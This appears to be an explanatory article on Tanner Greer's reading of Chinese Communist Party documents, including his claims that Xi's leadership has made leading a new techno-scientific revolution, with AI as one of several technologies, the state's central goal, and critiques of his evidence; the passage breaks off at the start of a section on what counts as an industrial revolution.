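# Tanner Greer on US–China Technology Competition and Chinese Strategic Thinking about AI

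## Who is Tanner Greer, and how does he read Chinese official texts?

Tanner Greer is an American essayist and translator who studies the Chinese Communist Party through the texts it publishes. He is deputy director of the Open Source Observatory at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute in New York, and writes a blog called The Scholar's Stage. In his reading, China's leaders see modern history as a series of technological revolutions and have made leading the next one the central task of the state. They expect artificial intelligence to be one of several technologies that matter in it.

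Nearly all the evidence for that reading comes from speeches, plans and Party journals. Studying a government through what it publishes is called open-source analysis (the term has nothing to do with open-source software). Its value depends on whether outsiders can learn what a secretive government intends from documents it wrote for its own purposes.

### Career and posts

Greer began the blog in 2007 under a pseudonym, as he recalled in *Welcome to the New Scholar's Stage*. He took a degree in history and politics at Brigham Young University–Hawaii in 2015 and worked as a journalist and essayist, writing for The New York Times, Foreign Affairs and Foreign Policy, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Tanner Greer* profile. His subjects range well beyond China. For Palladium, a quarterly magazine about governance, he has written on the Taliban, on the fear of mass panic and on how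 nineteenth-century Americans built institutions. American Affairs' *Tanner Greer* page carries "The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite", his essay on a book by two executives of the software company Palantir. (Techno-nationalism is the view that technological progress and national power feed each other and should advance together.)

Greer's work on Party documents grew out of the Palladium essays. In 2019 he translated a speech by Xi Jinping, China's president and the Party's general secretary, and witnesses before Congress later quoted the translation. *The Theory of History That Guides Xi Jinping*, which Palladium published in July 2020, gives the fullest early account of how he thinks Xi's ideas and China's foreign policy are connected. He announced the Center for Strategic Translation on 14 November 2022, according to the date on Palladium's *Tanner Greer* page. The American Governance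 Foundation, the nonprofit that publishes Palladium, set up the Center to translate and annotate Chinese documents of strategic interest that had no English version, and to teach young journalists, graduate students and government analysts to read them. Greer directed the Center and has said that he wrote or edited every introduction, glossary entry and report it published, so its commentary can fairly count as evidence of his own views.

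The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a think tank, made him a non-resident fellow on 30 July 2024. FPRI's *Announcing a New Asia Program Fellow* (2024) still described him as the Center's director. He has since written a report on Donald Trump's China policy. Also in 2024, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) started a China Strategy Initiative under Rush Doshi, who wrote *The Long Game*, a book on Chinese grand strategy. The Observatory was one of the initiative's first projects. *CFR Launches Ambitious New China Strategy Initiative* assigned it the question "What does China think?" and the job of digitizing and translating Chinese material in bulk.

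The China Open Source Observatory appears to be the Center's successor. Greer moved from the Center to the Observatory some time after July 2024, and the Observatory describes its mission in almost the same words the Center used. When FPRI updated his biography, it replaced the Center's name with the Observatory's and kept the description of the work. These matches in staff and wording do not establish a formal merger.

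The case for studying official texts is that published documents are the main source scholars of China have left. Scholars used to conduct field surveys, interview Party officials and visit archives. The Observatory explains on its home page that archives are now shutting, officials refuse interviews and even travel has become difficult.

### From slogan to policy

In *Xi Jinping and the Laws of History*, a short post on The Scholar's Stage, Greer described the method he used to write the 2020 essay. He started from the puzzle that Chinese leaders kept repeating that China was committed to a "path of peaceful development" while its defence budget soared. He distrusted the easy conclusion that the phrase was empty rhetoric.

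So Greer searched two volumes of *The Governance of China*, Xi's collected speeches in English, for the phrase and similar sentiments, checking the Chinese edition when he wanted the original wording. He then looked for later occasions when Xi would have had reason to return to the theme. The most important was a 2018 conference on foreign affairs. Xi's speech there was still unpublished, so Greer used summaries from Xinhua, the state news agency, and two long expositions by Yang Jiechi, then the senior official for foreign policy, in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. He gave Yang extra weight as arguably the most authoritative voice on diplomacy after Xi. He went further down the hierarchy, to newspaper commentaries and the Party School's social media account, only when a set phrase was still unclear.

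He also does not assume that words in Party documents have their ordinary meanings. "Democracy" means something different in a Party document than it does in English, and Xi and Yang rarely define their terms. Greer therefore takes a slogan's meaning to be the sum of the ideas that regularly appear beside it. "Peaceful development" repeatedly appeared alongside talk of the "trend of history", which led him to his thesis that Xi believes that history follows laws the Party can discover, and that these laws currently favour economic statecraft over war.

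Greer then asks who the audience was. A speech to the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership of some two dozen people, carries different information from a speech at Davos. Other translators also consider the audience. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, for example, treats the Politburo's group study sessions as a possible signal of what the leadership cares about. The session on 30 January 2026 dealt with breakthroughs in "future industries".

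Finally, he compares the words with what the state does. For "peaceful development", he listed the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad), new international lenders such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a preference for economic partnerships over military alliances, and the use of boycotts and market access to punish foreign critics. As the last item shows, he takes "peaceful development" to include economic coercion.

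When Greer reads plans and work reports, he pays attention to the order in which they list goals. The Government Work Report, which the premier delivers to the legislature each spring, put "expanding domestic demand" first among its economic goals in 2023. In 2024 it came third, behind a goal about modernizing industry and another about science and education. In *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science*, Greer took the new order as a statement of priorities. The order of goals is stronger evidence than the presence of a phrase, since almost every goal a government could have appears somewhere in such a report.

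The procedure's weakness is that it lets the reader select his evidence. Greer had marked nearly every "trend of history" passage on his first reading of Xi's speeches because he was already interested in what Marxism means to the modern Party. A reader who looks for historical determinism in several volumes of Xi will find a great deal of it, and the steps above don't require him to count the passages that suggest something else.

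### An example: "great changes unseen in a century"

The slogan "great changes unseen in a century" shows how the method works over a longer period. Chinese academics coined it after the 2008 financial crisis to describe American decline. Yang Jiechi brought it into official language in 2017, calling it a guiding tenet of Xi's thought on diplomacy. At the 2018 conference, Xi told diplomats and security officials that China was in its best period for development since the start of the modern era, that the world was undergoing these great changes, and that each trend stimulated the other.

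The phrase "great changes unseen in a century" doesn't specify the changes. The Center for Strategic Translation's *How to See and Recognize Great Changes Unseen in a Century* attributes this vagueness to the way slogans acquire meaning. A senior leader introduces a phrase with a clear broad sense but hazy details. Officials, propagandists and scholars then compete to attach their own projects to it. Some get their ideas into the official explanations, while others influence only the looser understanding that guides the people who carry out the policy. The leadership has reasons to keep slogans vague, since local officials can adapt a loose guideline to their own conditions and an aim that nobody has stated plainly is harder to oppose.

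To find out what the phrase had come to mean, the Center translated a March 2019 discussion in which two state think tanks asked six prominent scholars about it. All six took the "century" to mean the years since the First World War, when the European empires lost their global dominance and the United States and the Soviet Union rose. Five contrasted a declining West with a vigorous developing world, and most named Brexit and Trump's election as symptoms. They differed widely on what China should expect, with Jin Canrong emphasizing the opportunities and Zhu Feng the dangers.

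According to the Center, the six professors were speaking to the government, not for it, so their words are not a statement of policy. But an assumption that all six share points to a consensus that they either hold themselves or "believe they must appeal to". This is a sensible rule for reading such material, but as it implies, the text alone cannot show whether the professors believe the assumption or feel obliged to invoke it.

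The slogan then changed meaning but kept the same wording. By the Party congress of October 2022, Xi was using it alongside references to a backlash against globalization, foreign attempts to contain China and the need to prepare for "dangerous storms". Greer catches this change by reading the ideas around the phrase, whereas merely counting its appearances would miss it. The slogan is still in use. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that such changes were accelerating.

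### Belief or propaganda?

In the 2020 essay, Greer raised the objection that official language is propaganda, and that nobody should infer what Xi thinks from what he says. "It is possible this is all just talk," he wrote, and he suggested two motives for it. The government might try to look inevitable because it cannot make itself liked abroad, and Xi might announce that the Party has mastered history because he worries that his officials are losing faith.

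Greer replies by pointing to who heard the speeches. By July 2020, when he was writing in Palladium, Xi had twice summoned the whole Politburo, the country's senior military commanders, the leading foreign-affairs officials and every serving ambassador to hear him in person. Both times, Xi opened with a review of the trends of the age. Greer argued that a leader does not bring all his ambassadors home to recite propaganda to them, and that Xi was using the speeches to instruct these officials in how to do their jobs.

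This shows that the language is not only for foreigners, but it doesn't prove that Xi believes it. An instruction is evidence of what Xi wants officials to do, and Greer himself writes only that Xi "presumably believes" the doctrine. Making every official repeat a doctrine is also a way to test loyalty, whatever the doctrine says. The texts are also poor manuals. Greer found Yang's account of how to analyse the world historically "vague and impractical" because Yang celebrated Xi's conclusions without showing how anyone could reach them. The comparison with policy also has a timing problem. Xi launched the Belt and Road in 2013, four years before "great changes" became an official slogan, so the slogan cannot have caused it. Greer can answer that "peaceful development" is older than both, but then the newer phrase is a label for a course already chosen.

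Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister and a scholar of Xi's thought, reads the same material in a similar way but states the conclusion more strongly. In his 2022 essay *The World According to Xi Jinping*, he wrote, "Under Xi, ideology drives policy more often than the other way around." His evidence includes Xi's 2013 address to a Party conference on propaganda, which became public only through a leak. In it, Xi warned that regimes begin to disintegrate in the realm of ideas and that Western countries meant to overthrow the Party. The address is better evidence than a published speech because Xi was speaking to insiders, and it matches his public line.

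Rudd and Greer disagree about how much Xi has departed from his predecessors. Rudd argues that Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms from the late 1970s, set theory aside and that Xi brought it back. Greer writes in his essay that Xi inherited both his goal and his strategy from earlier leaders. If Rudd is right, much of China's present course could end when Xi leaves office, but if Greer is right, it would probably continue.

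Decoding China, a glossary of official terms written by China specialists, takes a more sceptical view of the vocabulary. According to its entry on "scientific", the word is used to present political choices as rational and inevitable. In the 2018 speech, Xi told officials to grasp China's place in a changing international landscape so that they could formulate foreign policy "scientifically". On this reading, the theory of history justifies decisions that leaders reached on other grounds. The record before Xi gives the sceptics some support, since it suggests that a phrase can circulate for decades without changing policy. Deng warned in 1989 that many people abroad wished China harm, and Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao repeated the warning, yet the Party kept tying China's economy to an order led by the United States.

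If officials compete to carry out a slogan, an analyst can predict a fair amount of what they will do without knowing whether Xi believes it. His belief becomes important when a policy gets expensive, because a leader who thinks the policy is historically necessary will continue it longer than one who merely found it convenient. Budgets and changes of priority are better evidence of that belief than repetition of the slogan.

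### Party vocabulary

A few more terms recur in the documents Greer reads. The Central Committee is the Party's main decision-making body on paper, but it mostly confirms what the Politburo has already decided. "National rejuvenation" means China's return to its former greatness, with a target date of 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. The "century of humiliation" is the period when foreign powers invaded China and took territory from it, from the First Opium War, which ended in 1842, to the Communist victory of 1949.

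Historical materialism is Marx's theory that changes in how a society produces things drive changes in its politics and institutions. The Basic Line is the Party's formal statement of its central task, which since the 1980s has been "economic construction". Self-reliance is the goal of not depending on foreign suppliers for key science and technology. "New quality productive forces" is the Party's name for growth from advanced technology instead of from more labour, property and infrastructure.

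Most of Greer's argument depends on the phrase "new round of techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation", or techno-scientific revolution for short. It means a rare period when new technologies remake the world economy and the ranking of powers. The phrase entered Party language in 2013, at one of the first Politburo study sessions Xi organized, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *New Round of Techno-Scientific Revolution and Industrial Transformation*. Chinese leaders use it for a group of technologies that they expect to have as large an effect as steam power, electricity or the computer.

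## What does Greer say China's leaders believe about history, technology and threats?

Greer has given three main accounts of what China's leaders believe. In his 2020 account, they expected the integration of the world economy to shift power towards China. In his 2024 account, they expected a technological upheaval and wanted China to lead it. By his 2026 account, leading it had become the purpose of the whole Chinese state. Historical materialism is part of all three accounts, but the trend the Party is counting on has changed.

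### Laws of history

In the 2020 essay, Greer traced Xi's talk of historical laws to the Party's constitution, where the case for Party rule opens with the claim that Marxism-Leninism reveals the laws by which human society develops. The Party's argument is that other governments serve a class or a faction, whose interests distort their judgment. A party with a scientific theory of history can see where the world is heading, and so has the right to lead. Xi could hardly stop invoking historical laws without weakening the Party's claim to power.

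These laws rest on what Marxists call the productive forces, meaning the labour, tools and techniques a society uses to make things. In a 2017 speech at Davos, which Greer quoted in Palladium, Xi told business leaders that globalization was "a natural outcome of scientific and technological progress" and that no person or country had created it. It followed that none could stop it. He said much the same about the shift from a world with one dominant power to a world with several. In this view, crises and trade disputes were "contradictions", obstacles that the same productive forces had created and that could not reverse the general trend.

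The policy of "peaceful development" depended on the forecast that the world would keep integrating. In July 2020, with a pandemic closing borders, that was no longer a safe assumption. Greer ended the essay by asking what would happen if Xi had misread the trend. He thought the Party was "not ideologically prepared" for that and did not try to predict which tools it would turn to.

From 2022 the United States imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, which made it harder for China to enter the part of the world economy it most wanted to join. Greer's next major account seems to answer his own question. In that account, productive forces still decide which countries rise, but China now has to invent the decisive technologies instead of acquiring them through trade.

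### The three premises

Greer and Nancy Yu, a research assistant at the Center for Strategic Translation, published "Xi Believes China Can Win a Scientific Revolution" in Foreign Policy in April 2024. Western economists were baffled that a government facing a property bust, heavy debts and weak consumer spending had responded with science policy. Greer wrote that to them it looked like using a wrench to cook an egg. He doubted that the Politburo had overlooked something so obvious, and argued that its policy made sense if one accepted three premises.

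Greer says China's leaders hold three beliefs. The first is that scientific and technological power matters more than anything else for national strength and economic growth. The second is that this power advances in sudden leaps, and the countries that leap first get most of the wealth and influence. The third is that the next leap has already begun. Someone who held only the first belief could be content to catch up gradually. The second makes timing decisive, and the third means that a government that spends this decade fixing other problems may miss its chance.

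Xi set out most of this reasoning in a 2016 speech to Chinese scientists. He said that some states recognize a technological revolution, "seize" a "rare opportunity", and then quickly gain economic, scientific and military strength. The speech draws on the conventional history of three industrial revolutions. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, did much to shape the idea of a fourth, and Greer thinks he clearly influenced Xi's wording. Greer has doubts about dividing history this way, but he says the Politburo does not share them.

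He and Yu name four sources for the leadership's story:

- Marx's historical materialism
- the "New Culture" intellectuals of the early twentieth century, who tried to explain why China had fallen victim to imperialism
- triumphal propaganda about China's modern rise
- Western scholarship on why great powers rise and fall

Marx's theory alone doesn't account for the three premises, because it doesn't say that the first country to industrialize will dominate the rest. That idea is closer to the work of Western historians such as Paul Kennedy, who tied the rise and fall of powers to their relative economic strength. Chinese thinkers first came to care about technology because of rivalry with foreign powers. Yu's *Why Science Dominates China's Political Culture* traces the standing of science in China back a century and a half, long before the Communist Party was founded.

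Rudd attributes more to Marx than Greer and Yu do, and describes Xi's economic policy as a gradual shift to "Marxist orthodoxy". If Greer and Yu are right about where the commitment to technology comes from, it could continue under a successor who had no interest in Marx.

Marx is also an awkward authority for a ruling party to cite. In his theory, new productive forces come into conflict with the existing political order and eventually replace it. India's World's *Xi Jinping and the Unsettling Logic of Marxist History* argues that if artificial intelligence and biotechnology really are revolutionary, they should therefore create pressure for a different kind of politics in China, in which the Party might become marginal. Party theorists reply that the Party can guide historical forces instead of submitting to them, that China's system has already adapted, or that the relations needing reform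 are those inside firms. The last reply preserves Marx's theory by narrowing it, since he had the whole social order in mind. The difficulty doesn't refute Greer's account of what Chinese leaders think, but it suggests that they use the parts of Marx that suit a programme they also hold for other reasons.

### The Qing warning and the American model

The Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912, is the standard Chinese example of a great power that failed to see a technological revolution coming. In the 2016 speech, Xi said that China had missed one such revolution after another and had sunk from a world power to a "semi-colonial, semi-feudal country subject to bullying". Chinese schoolchildren learn a shorter version, which the Center for Strategic Translation translates as "the backward will be beaten".

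The same history appears in formal policy. According to China's 2016 national strategy for innovation-driven development, a major cause of the country's modern stagnation was that it "let previous technological revolutions pass it by" (translation by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University). The strategy is better evidence for Greer's reading than a speech would be, because ministries have to write their own plans to fit it.

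China's leaders see the United States as the example to follow. Deng Xiaoping made it the benchmark for China's modernization. In *America Against America* (1991), Wang Huning described his shock at America's "awe-inspiring material civilization" and concluded that anyone who wants to overtake the Americans must surpass them in science and technology. The Party can therefore admire American science and technology while rejecting American politics. Wang later became the fourth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, and Greer calls him Xi's favoured court intellectual.

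### A security think tank on the rise of great powers

Greer's most surprising evidence comes from *National Security and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (2021), a book that searches for general laws behind the success and failure of states. Nine analysts wrote it at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. The Center for Strategic Translation has published one chapter in English as *General Laws of the Rise of Great Powers*.

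Greer was struck that the chapter has no general discussion of military strategy and nothing on taxation, public debt, espionage or ideological subversion. He summed up its thesis as "national power is a function of total factor productivity". Total factor productivity is the part of economic output not explained by the amount of labour and capital, and economists often use its growth as a rough measure of technological progress. Greer concluded that if officials share the analysts' view, they cannot expect technological dominance by 2027, the year some Americans give for a possible attack on Taiwan, and their plan would succeed most easily in peacetime.

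The chapter discusses a wider range of factors than Greer's summary does. "Total factor productivity" is his phrase, while the analysts call population, territory and natural resources "the most fundamental factors". They attribute the decline of Portugal and the Netherlands to having too few people and too little land. They also praise manufacturing, strong government, openness to trade and, at length, a powerful leader. They briefly discuss armies too, noting that the Song dynasty led the world in wealth and technology but its neighbours' cavalry kept it from dominating Asia. That example is evidence against the idea that technology decides everything.

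Even so, Greer's reading captures what the chapter implies for China, which is that technology is the main thing it has left to change. The CICIR analysts treat population and territory as prerequisites, and China already meets them. They argue that late developers can rise by copying, but that becoming the dominant power takes revolutionary innovation of the kind Britain and the United States achieved. They also credit technological progress with seven-eighths of the growth in American income per head in the first half of the twentieth century, which is in effect a claim about productivity.

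The chapter shows that the technological theory of power has reached the security establishment, but not that it has displaced other theories there. Its translator, Dylan Levi King, believes CICIR is speaking to the leadership or to people who advise it. He also thinks the probable author works in CICIR's institute for world economics, which would help explain why the chapter contains so little about war. The scholarship is uneven. The Center's editors could not find sources for the economic statistics, and they noticed that the analysts had reversed the meaning of a passage by the American writer Fareed Zakaria. Greer acknowledges that CICIR doesn't speak for the whole system and that Chinese writing on conventional security is easy to find.

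### Why a liberal world feels unsafe to the Party

Most of Greer's writing on threats predates his work on technology, and the danger it describes is the spread of ideas. In the Palladium essay, he wrote that Chinese communists believe a world order built on liberal ideals "cannot safely accommodate a Leninist power", meaning a state in which one disciplined party monopolizes politics and directs society. It would follow that China has to change the existing order as well as grow rich inside it. In *China's Plans to Win Control of the Global Order*, a 2020 essay for Tablet magazine, Greer wrote that Xi and the communists who rule with him see it as their role to guide the rest of the world, as well as China, into a new age.

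In *The challenge of ideological insecurities*, written for a debate run by Australia's Lowy Institute, Greer explained where the fear comes from. Party leaders see one enemy behind the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, the "colour revolutions" in former Soviet states, the Arab Spring and the protest movements in Hong Kong and Taiwan. They believe this enemy has learned to overthrow governments by spreading values. Party directives therefore warn officials about independent courts and universal human rights rather than American nuclear weapons or the US alliance with Japan.

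Other evidence supports this description. Document 9, a directive the Party's General Office issued in April 2013, listed seven "false ideological trends, positions, and activities". ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) notes that the Party did not mean the public to see the directive, so it is hard to dismiss as a message for foreigners. CSIS quotes Xi as saying in 2016 that hostile Western forces had always regarded China's growth as a threat to Western values.

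This fear leads to a wide definition of national security. If the enemy attacks through ideas, guarding the border is not enough, and the security services must also watch the internet, classrooms and places of worship. In 2014 Xi introduced what Greer called a "holistic" approach to national security (the Center's translators prefer "total"). It covered culture, the economy, technology and the environment as well as military defence. Political security, which means keeping the Party in power, came first, and Xi called it "our fundamental task".

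In 2022 the Party distributed a 150-page textbook on the doctrine to its committees at every level, and the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security* translates the chapter on political security. No other field of security, not even military security, has its own chapter. The textbook describes viral outrage that ends in protest as planned by hostile forces, and it rules out compromise in ideological conflict. The Center's editors trace this fear to Mao, who was alarmed in 1958 when US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles spoke of speeding up the "evolution" of communist states by peaceful means.

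Greer concluded that a lasting accommodation between China and the West would require major sacrifices. The Party doesn't accept that Western governments have no control over their own historians, activists and exiles, so it would keep feeling threatened until those governments silenced them. Another contributor to the debate, in the Lowy Institute's *China and the Rules-based order*, described a more limited intermediate goal, which is for other countries to accept authoritarian government as legitimate. The two views differ on what would make the Party feel safe. Foreign governments could grant that acceptance, but they would cease to be liberal if they silenced their citizens.

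The two views are not fully independent, though. The Lowy contributor adopts the analyst Daniel Tobin's description of China's ultimate aims, and Greer says in *The World That China Wants (III)* that his 2020 essays were strongly influenced by Tobin's testimony to Congress.

These fears are somewhat at odds with the theory of technological revolutions. When an interviewer asked in 2024 what Xi had learned from the Soviet collapse, Greer answered in *More on Xi Jinping's Industrial Drive + London Meet Up* that, in Xi's preferred account, the Soviet Union fell because its Party members stopped believing. Technology plays only a small part in that account, whereas Xi blames China's nineteenth-century humiliation on missed inventions. The two explanations support different policies, because inventors need foreign contacts and room to disagree, and those who guard the Party's beliefs want less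 of both. Self-reliance eases the conflict somewhat, since technology that China makes for itself adds to its strength without leaving it dependent on a hostile country.

### A new meaning for the Basic Line

In *China and the Future of Science*, a speech to American technologists, Greer (2026) argued that a Leninist system needs a goal and starts to fall apart without one. He compared it to the bus in the film *Speed*, which will explode if it slows down. In his account, the Chinese system's goal was first to seize power, then to wage class struggle and, from the 1980s, to get rich. Now it is to lead humanity through the next techno-scientific revolution, and everyone from Party members to soldiers must work towards that.

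The Basic Line still names "economic construction" as the central task, which is an obvious difficulty for Greer's account. In 2023 he thought Xi might rewrite it. He now argues that Xi kept the wording but changed what officials must do to follow it, in three steps.

At the 2017 Party congress, Xi redefined the "principal contradiction", the Party's term for the main problem society must solve at its present stage. Under Deng it had been the gap between what people needed and China's "backward social production", and the remedy was growth. Xi replaced it with the gap between people's wish for a better life and "unbalanced and inadequate development". This change implied that China was no longer backward and allowed for aims other than growth.

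The 2022 Party congress made national rejuvenation through "Chinese-style modernization" the Party's overall task. Xi said innovation was at the core of that modernization, and the congress called a modern industrial system its material and technological foundation. The third step was the Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The recommendations, published in October 2025, ranked a modern industrial system first among the strategic tasks and self-reliance in science and technology second. The final plan, released in March 2026, sets a target of more than 7% average annual growth in research and development spending.

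Appointments also support this reading. Chatham House's *China's new scientists* (2023) counted five prominent scientists among the 24 members of the Politburo chosen in 2022, and linked their promotion to Xi's drive for self-reliance. Budgets and appointments are harder to dismiss as evidence than slogans. Much like Greer, the Hoover Institution (2025) concluded that Xi is gambling on science to put China at the front of a new industrial revolution.

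The sequence does not settle whether technology has replaced growth as the goal or become the preferred way of getting it. Brookings' *Unleashing "new quality productive forces"*, a 2024 commentary, agrees with Greer that China has abandoned the policy of maximizing growth and now puts technology first. But it also points out that Xi made "a substantial increase in total factor productivity" the test of whether the new productive forces have succeeded. This lends some support to Greer's use of the phrase for the CICIR chapter, but it also makes the new goal look less new. On the Brookings reading, Xi still wants fast growth and believes technology will deliver it. If a technology programme succeeded in the laboratory but did nothing for incomes, a leadership that wanted growth would cut it, while one with the goal Greer describes would keep funding it.

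Brookings also dates the change earlier. Chinese officials first tried to close a technological gap with the West after the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, and the modern turn from market reform towards technology began with a science plan in December 2005, seven years before Xi took power. According to Brookings, Xi added the Marxist vocabulary, more central control, and the ambition to create new industries instead of mastering established ones. This fits Greer's view that Xi inherited most of his programme, but it fits less well with the idea that the system acquired a new purpose between 2017 and 2025.

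American pressure is a simpler explanation for part of the plan. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes the plan as more "security-driven" than its predecessor, which Beijing drafted before the main US chip controls. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China traces the plan's measures for using computing power efficiently to the same controls. A government cut off from foreign chips would seek self-reliance whatever it believed about the Qing dynasty. But the controls cannot explain a slogan from 2013 or a national strategy from 2016, which came before them. Greer himself wrote in 2024 that the technology war had made science far more important in Beijing's policy debates, so most likely the belief came first and the controls made it urgent.

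The forum also gives reason to doubt that the whole system serves one goal. Chinese leaders expect clean energy to be among the technologies that drive the coming revolution, and Chinese factories can make about 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year. Yet Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University finds that the plan does little or nothing to displace coal, and he notes that laying off miners and closing companies that pay taxes is politically hard. Ben Murphy of CSET notes that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their own technical routes and research partners, because discoveries in state laboratories too seldom become products. Those companies have ordinary commercial reasons to go along, whatever they believe about the laws of history. For example, the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic goods in government purchasing, which could help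 a chip maker win contracts.

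## Does Greer think China's plan will work, and how much of it depends on AI?

Greer has been more definite about what China's leaders are attempting than about whether they will succeed. In the 2024 Foreign Policy essay, he and Nancy Yu called the strategy a gamble that the world is about to go through an economic change as large as the Industrial Revolution and that China will lead it. "Neither bet is certain," they wrote. China could also win one bet and lose the other, for example by becoming the leading scientific power in a period when no new technology changes very much.

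They did see some early successes. China led the world in sales of electric vehicles, Huawei's suppliers were making advanced chips, and Bloomberg Economics estimated that by 2026 high-tech industry might contribute more to the Chinese economy than real estate. These successes are little help in judging the first bet, since electric cars can replace real estate as a source of growth without starting an industrial revolution. They do suggest a middling outcome, in which there is no revolution but China is still better off for having tried.

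Greer admitted on his blog that the essay's ending was "a bit weaselly" and put this down to his own uncertainty. His estimate of the plan's chances depended partly on what AI would do for the economy, and he had doubts about that.

### The Soviet warning

The communist governments of Europe made similar bets in the middle of the twentieth century. The Soviet Union hoped to lead the computer revolution, and the Eastern Bloc hoped to become the world's main centre of high-end manufacturing. In Greer and Yu's account, the new industries did not develop, new technologies did not spread through the economy, and the products could not compete on price with East Asian or Western ones. By the 1980s these governments had to adopt austerity, and then they collapsed. The Chinese Communist Party blames the Soviet collapse on corruption, liberal ideas and foreign subversion, so its propagandists have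 little to say about economies that put too much hope in new technology.

A reader replied under Greer's post that the Soviets were right to pursue technology but were "lousy at it for various institutional reasons". The reader argued that they would have fallen behind even faster if they had ignored it, and that China is not notably bad at it. Someone doubted this in an unsigned reply in the same thread, citing the Eastern Bloc, whose governments borrowed heavily to build a new technological base and then could not survive the debt. On that view, the regimes, though perhaps not their people, would have done better not to try. Another reader objected that the Soviet Union's own foreign debt was only $66 billion, which higher productivity, lower defence spending or higher oil prices would have made manageable.

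The comparison is weaker on debt, because China owes most of its debt at home and in its own currency, so foreign creditors have much less power over it than they had over Eastern Europe. The failure to spread new technologies is more relevant, because Chinese planners complain that too few discoveries in state laboratories become products. But Chinese cars and batteries compete on price around the world, which Soviet computers never did.

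### Why Beijing would need peace

Greer thought perhaps the most important conclusion he had left out of the Foreign Policy essay was about time. Some American analysts believe China will be ready to go to war by 2027. If they are right, the US Navy can't risk retiring ships now to buy better ones later, and the United States may not be able to concentrate on defending Ukraine.

Greer's argument against the early date draws on the CICIR study of great powers. Leaders who put technology first can't expect to dominate it by 2027, and they won't know for years whether China is leading the new revolution. Greer wrote that the plan "succeeds most readily if those are years of peace". He didn't explain why, but a war over Taiwan would close export markets and cut off the foreign equipment that China still buys.

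In *EMERGENCY POD*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk (Schneider, Ottinger and Welch, 2025), Greer similarly guessed that Beijing would see the turmoil of Trump's second term as confirmation that time was on its side. He therefore did not expect Beijing to move faster on Taiwan unless Taiwan did something provocative.

The inference is reasonable, but it is about what Beijing would prefer. China's leaders could have an army ready by 2027 and still prefer to wait, but governments sometimes fight wars they had not planned. The argument also holds only while China's leaders think they are winning, because they would have less reason to be patient if they decided that the technological bet had failed.

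### The 2026 figures

By early 2026 Greer sounded more impressed. In his speech to American technologists, he used a ranking of universities by the number of highly cited papers they publish. He said six of the top ten were American in 2005 (the data he cites cover 2006 to 2009). Now Harvard, in third place, is the only American university left in the top ten. Zhejiang University is first, and eight of the top ten are Chinese. In lists of leading research institutions from the scientific publisher Nature, all of the top 25 in chemistry and 19 of the top 20 in the geosciences are Chinese. The United States still leads in the biological sciences.

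He argued that China's lead in research had turned into a lead in industry. Chinese researchers began to dominate academic work on batteries more than a decade ago, and China now makes about 80% of the world's battery cells. Chinese firms buy more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. China has 102 nuclear reactors running or under construction, up from fewer than 30 fifteen years ago, and it is the only country where the unit cost of building reactors has fallen over the past decade.

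Greer himself pointed out that counts of papers leave out classified work and companies' private research. He added that Chinese scientists are under great pressure to publish, and that some cheat or join "citation cartels", groups that cite each other to raise their scores. He also conceded in a footnote that measures based on the share of a university's papers that are highly cited, instead of the total number, are "far friendlier to the United States".

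His main reply was that the trend is what matters and that the critics had "lost the thread". He compared them to people who list the flaws of each new AI model and miss how much better it is than the models of four years earlier.

This addresses the objection that Chinese science still has flaws, but not the possibility of a bias that grows over time. If citation cartels have spread, or if American companies now publish less of their best work in journals, the trend is exaggerated too. The industrial examples are better evidence because they don't depend on citation counts. However, they show China making existing technologies more cheaply and in larger numbers. Other countries invented the lithium-ion battery, the industrial robot and the nuclear reactor. The second bet requires China to pioneer new technologies, which the CICIR analysts themselves distinguished from catching up.

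Greer overstates a finding from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank that tracks research in 74 technologies. He says that in 66 of them, most of the institutions publishing the highest-impact work are Chinese. ASPI (2025) wrote that China "leads in 66 of the 74 technologies", meaning it publishes more of the most-cited 10% of papers than any other country. A country can do that without having most of the top institutions.

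The institute's "high monopoly risk" rating is closer to Greer's wording. It requires a country to have at least eight of the top ten institutions and more than three times the high-impact output of its nearest competitor. China had that rating in 33 technologies in the data Greer used. This supports his claim about majorities for those 33, but the published totals do not establish it for the other 33. The trend he described has continued. In its 2026 update, ASPI put China ahead in 69 technologies and gave it the high-risk rating in 41.

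The tracker measures research effort, which the institute treats as a sign of future rather than present strength. In AI, the two can differ widely. China leads the tracker in natural language processing and has a high monopoly rating in generative AI. Yet Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics notes, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the new Five-Year Plan, that people usually describe Chinese AI labs as fast followers of American ones.

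Greer did not say in the speech whether China's plan would work. He made the narrower claim that Chinese science would keep advancing through political or economic trouble, even "if Xi Jinping dies of a stroke tomorrow", because the laboratories already exist and the scientists are trained. The Soviet comparison suggests some caution about this claim. Russia inherited laboratories and trained scientists in 1991, but the money ran out and many of the scientists left.

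### What would count as a revolution?

The first bet depends on what counts as an industrial revolution, and Greer's standard is high. It comes from his 2022 Scholar's Stage essay *Has Technological Progress Stalled*, a response to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel argues that progress largely stopped around the 1970s, except in computing, and Greer thought this was not pessimistic enough.

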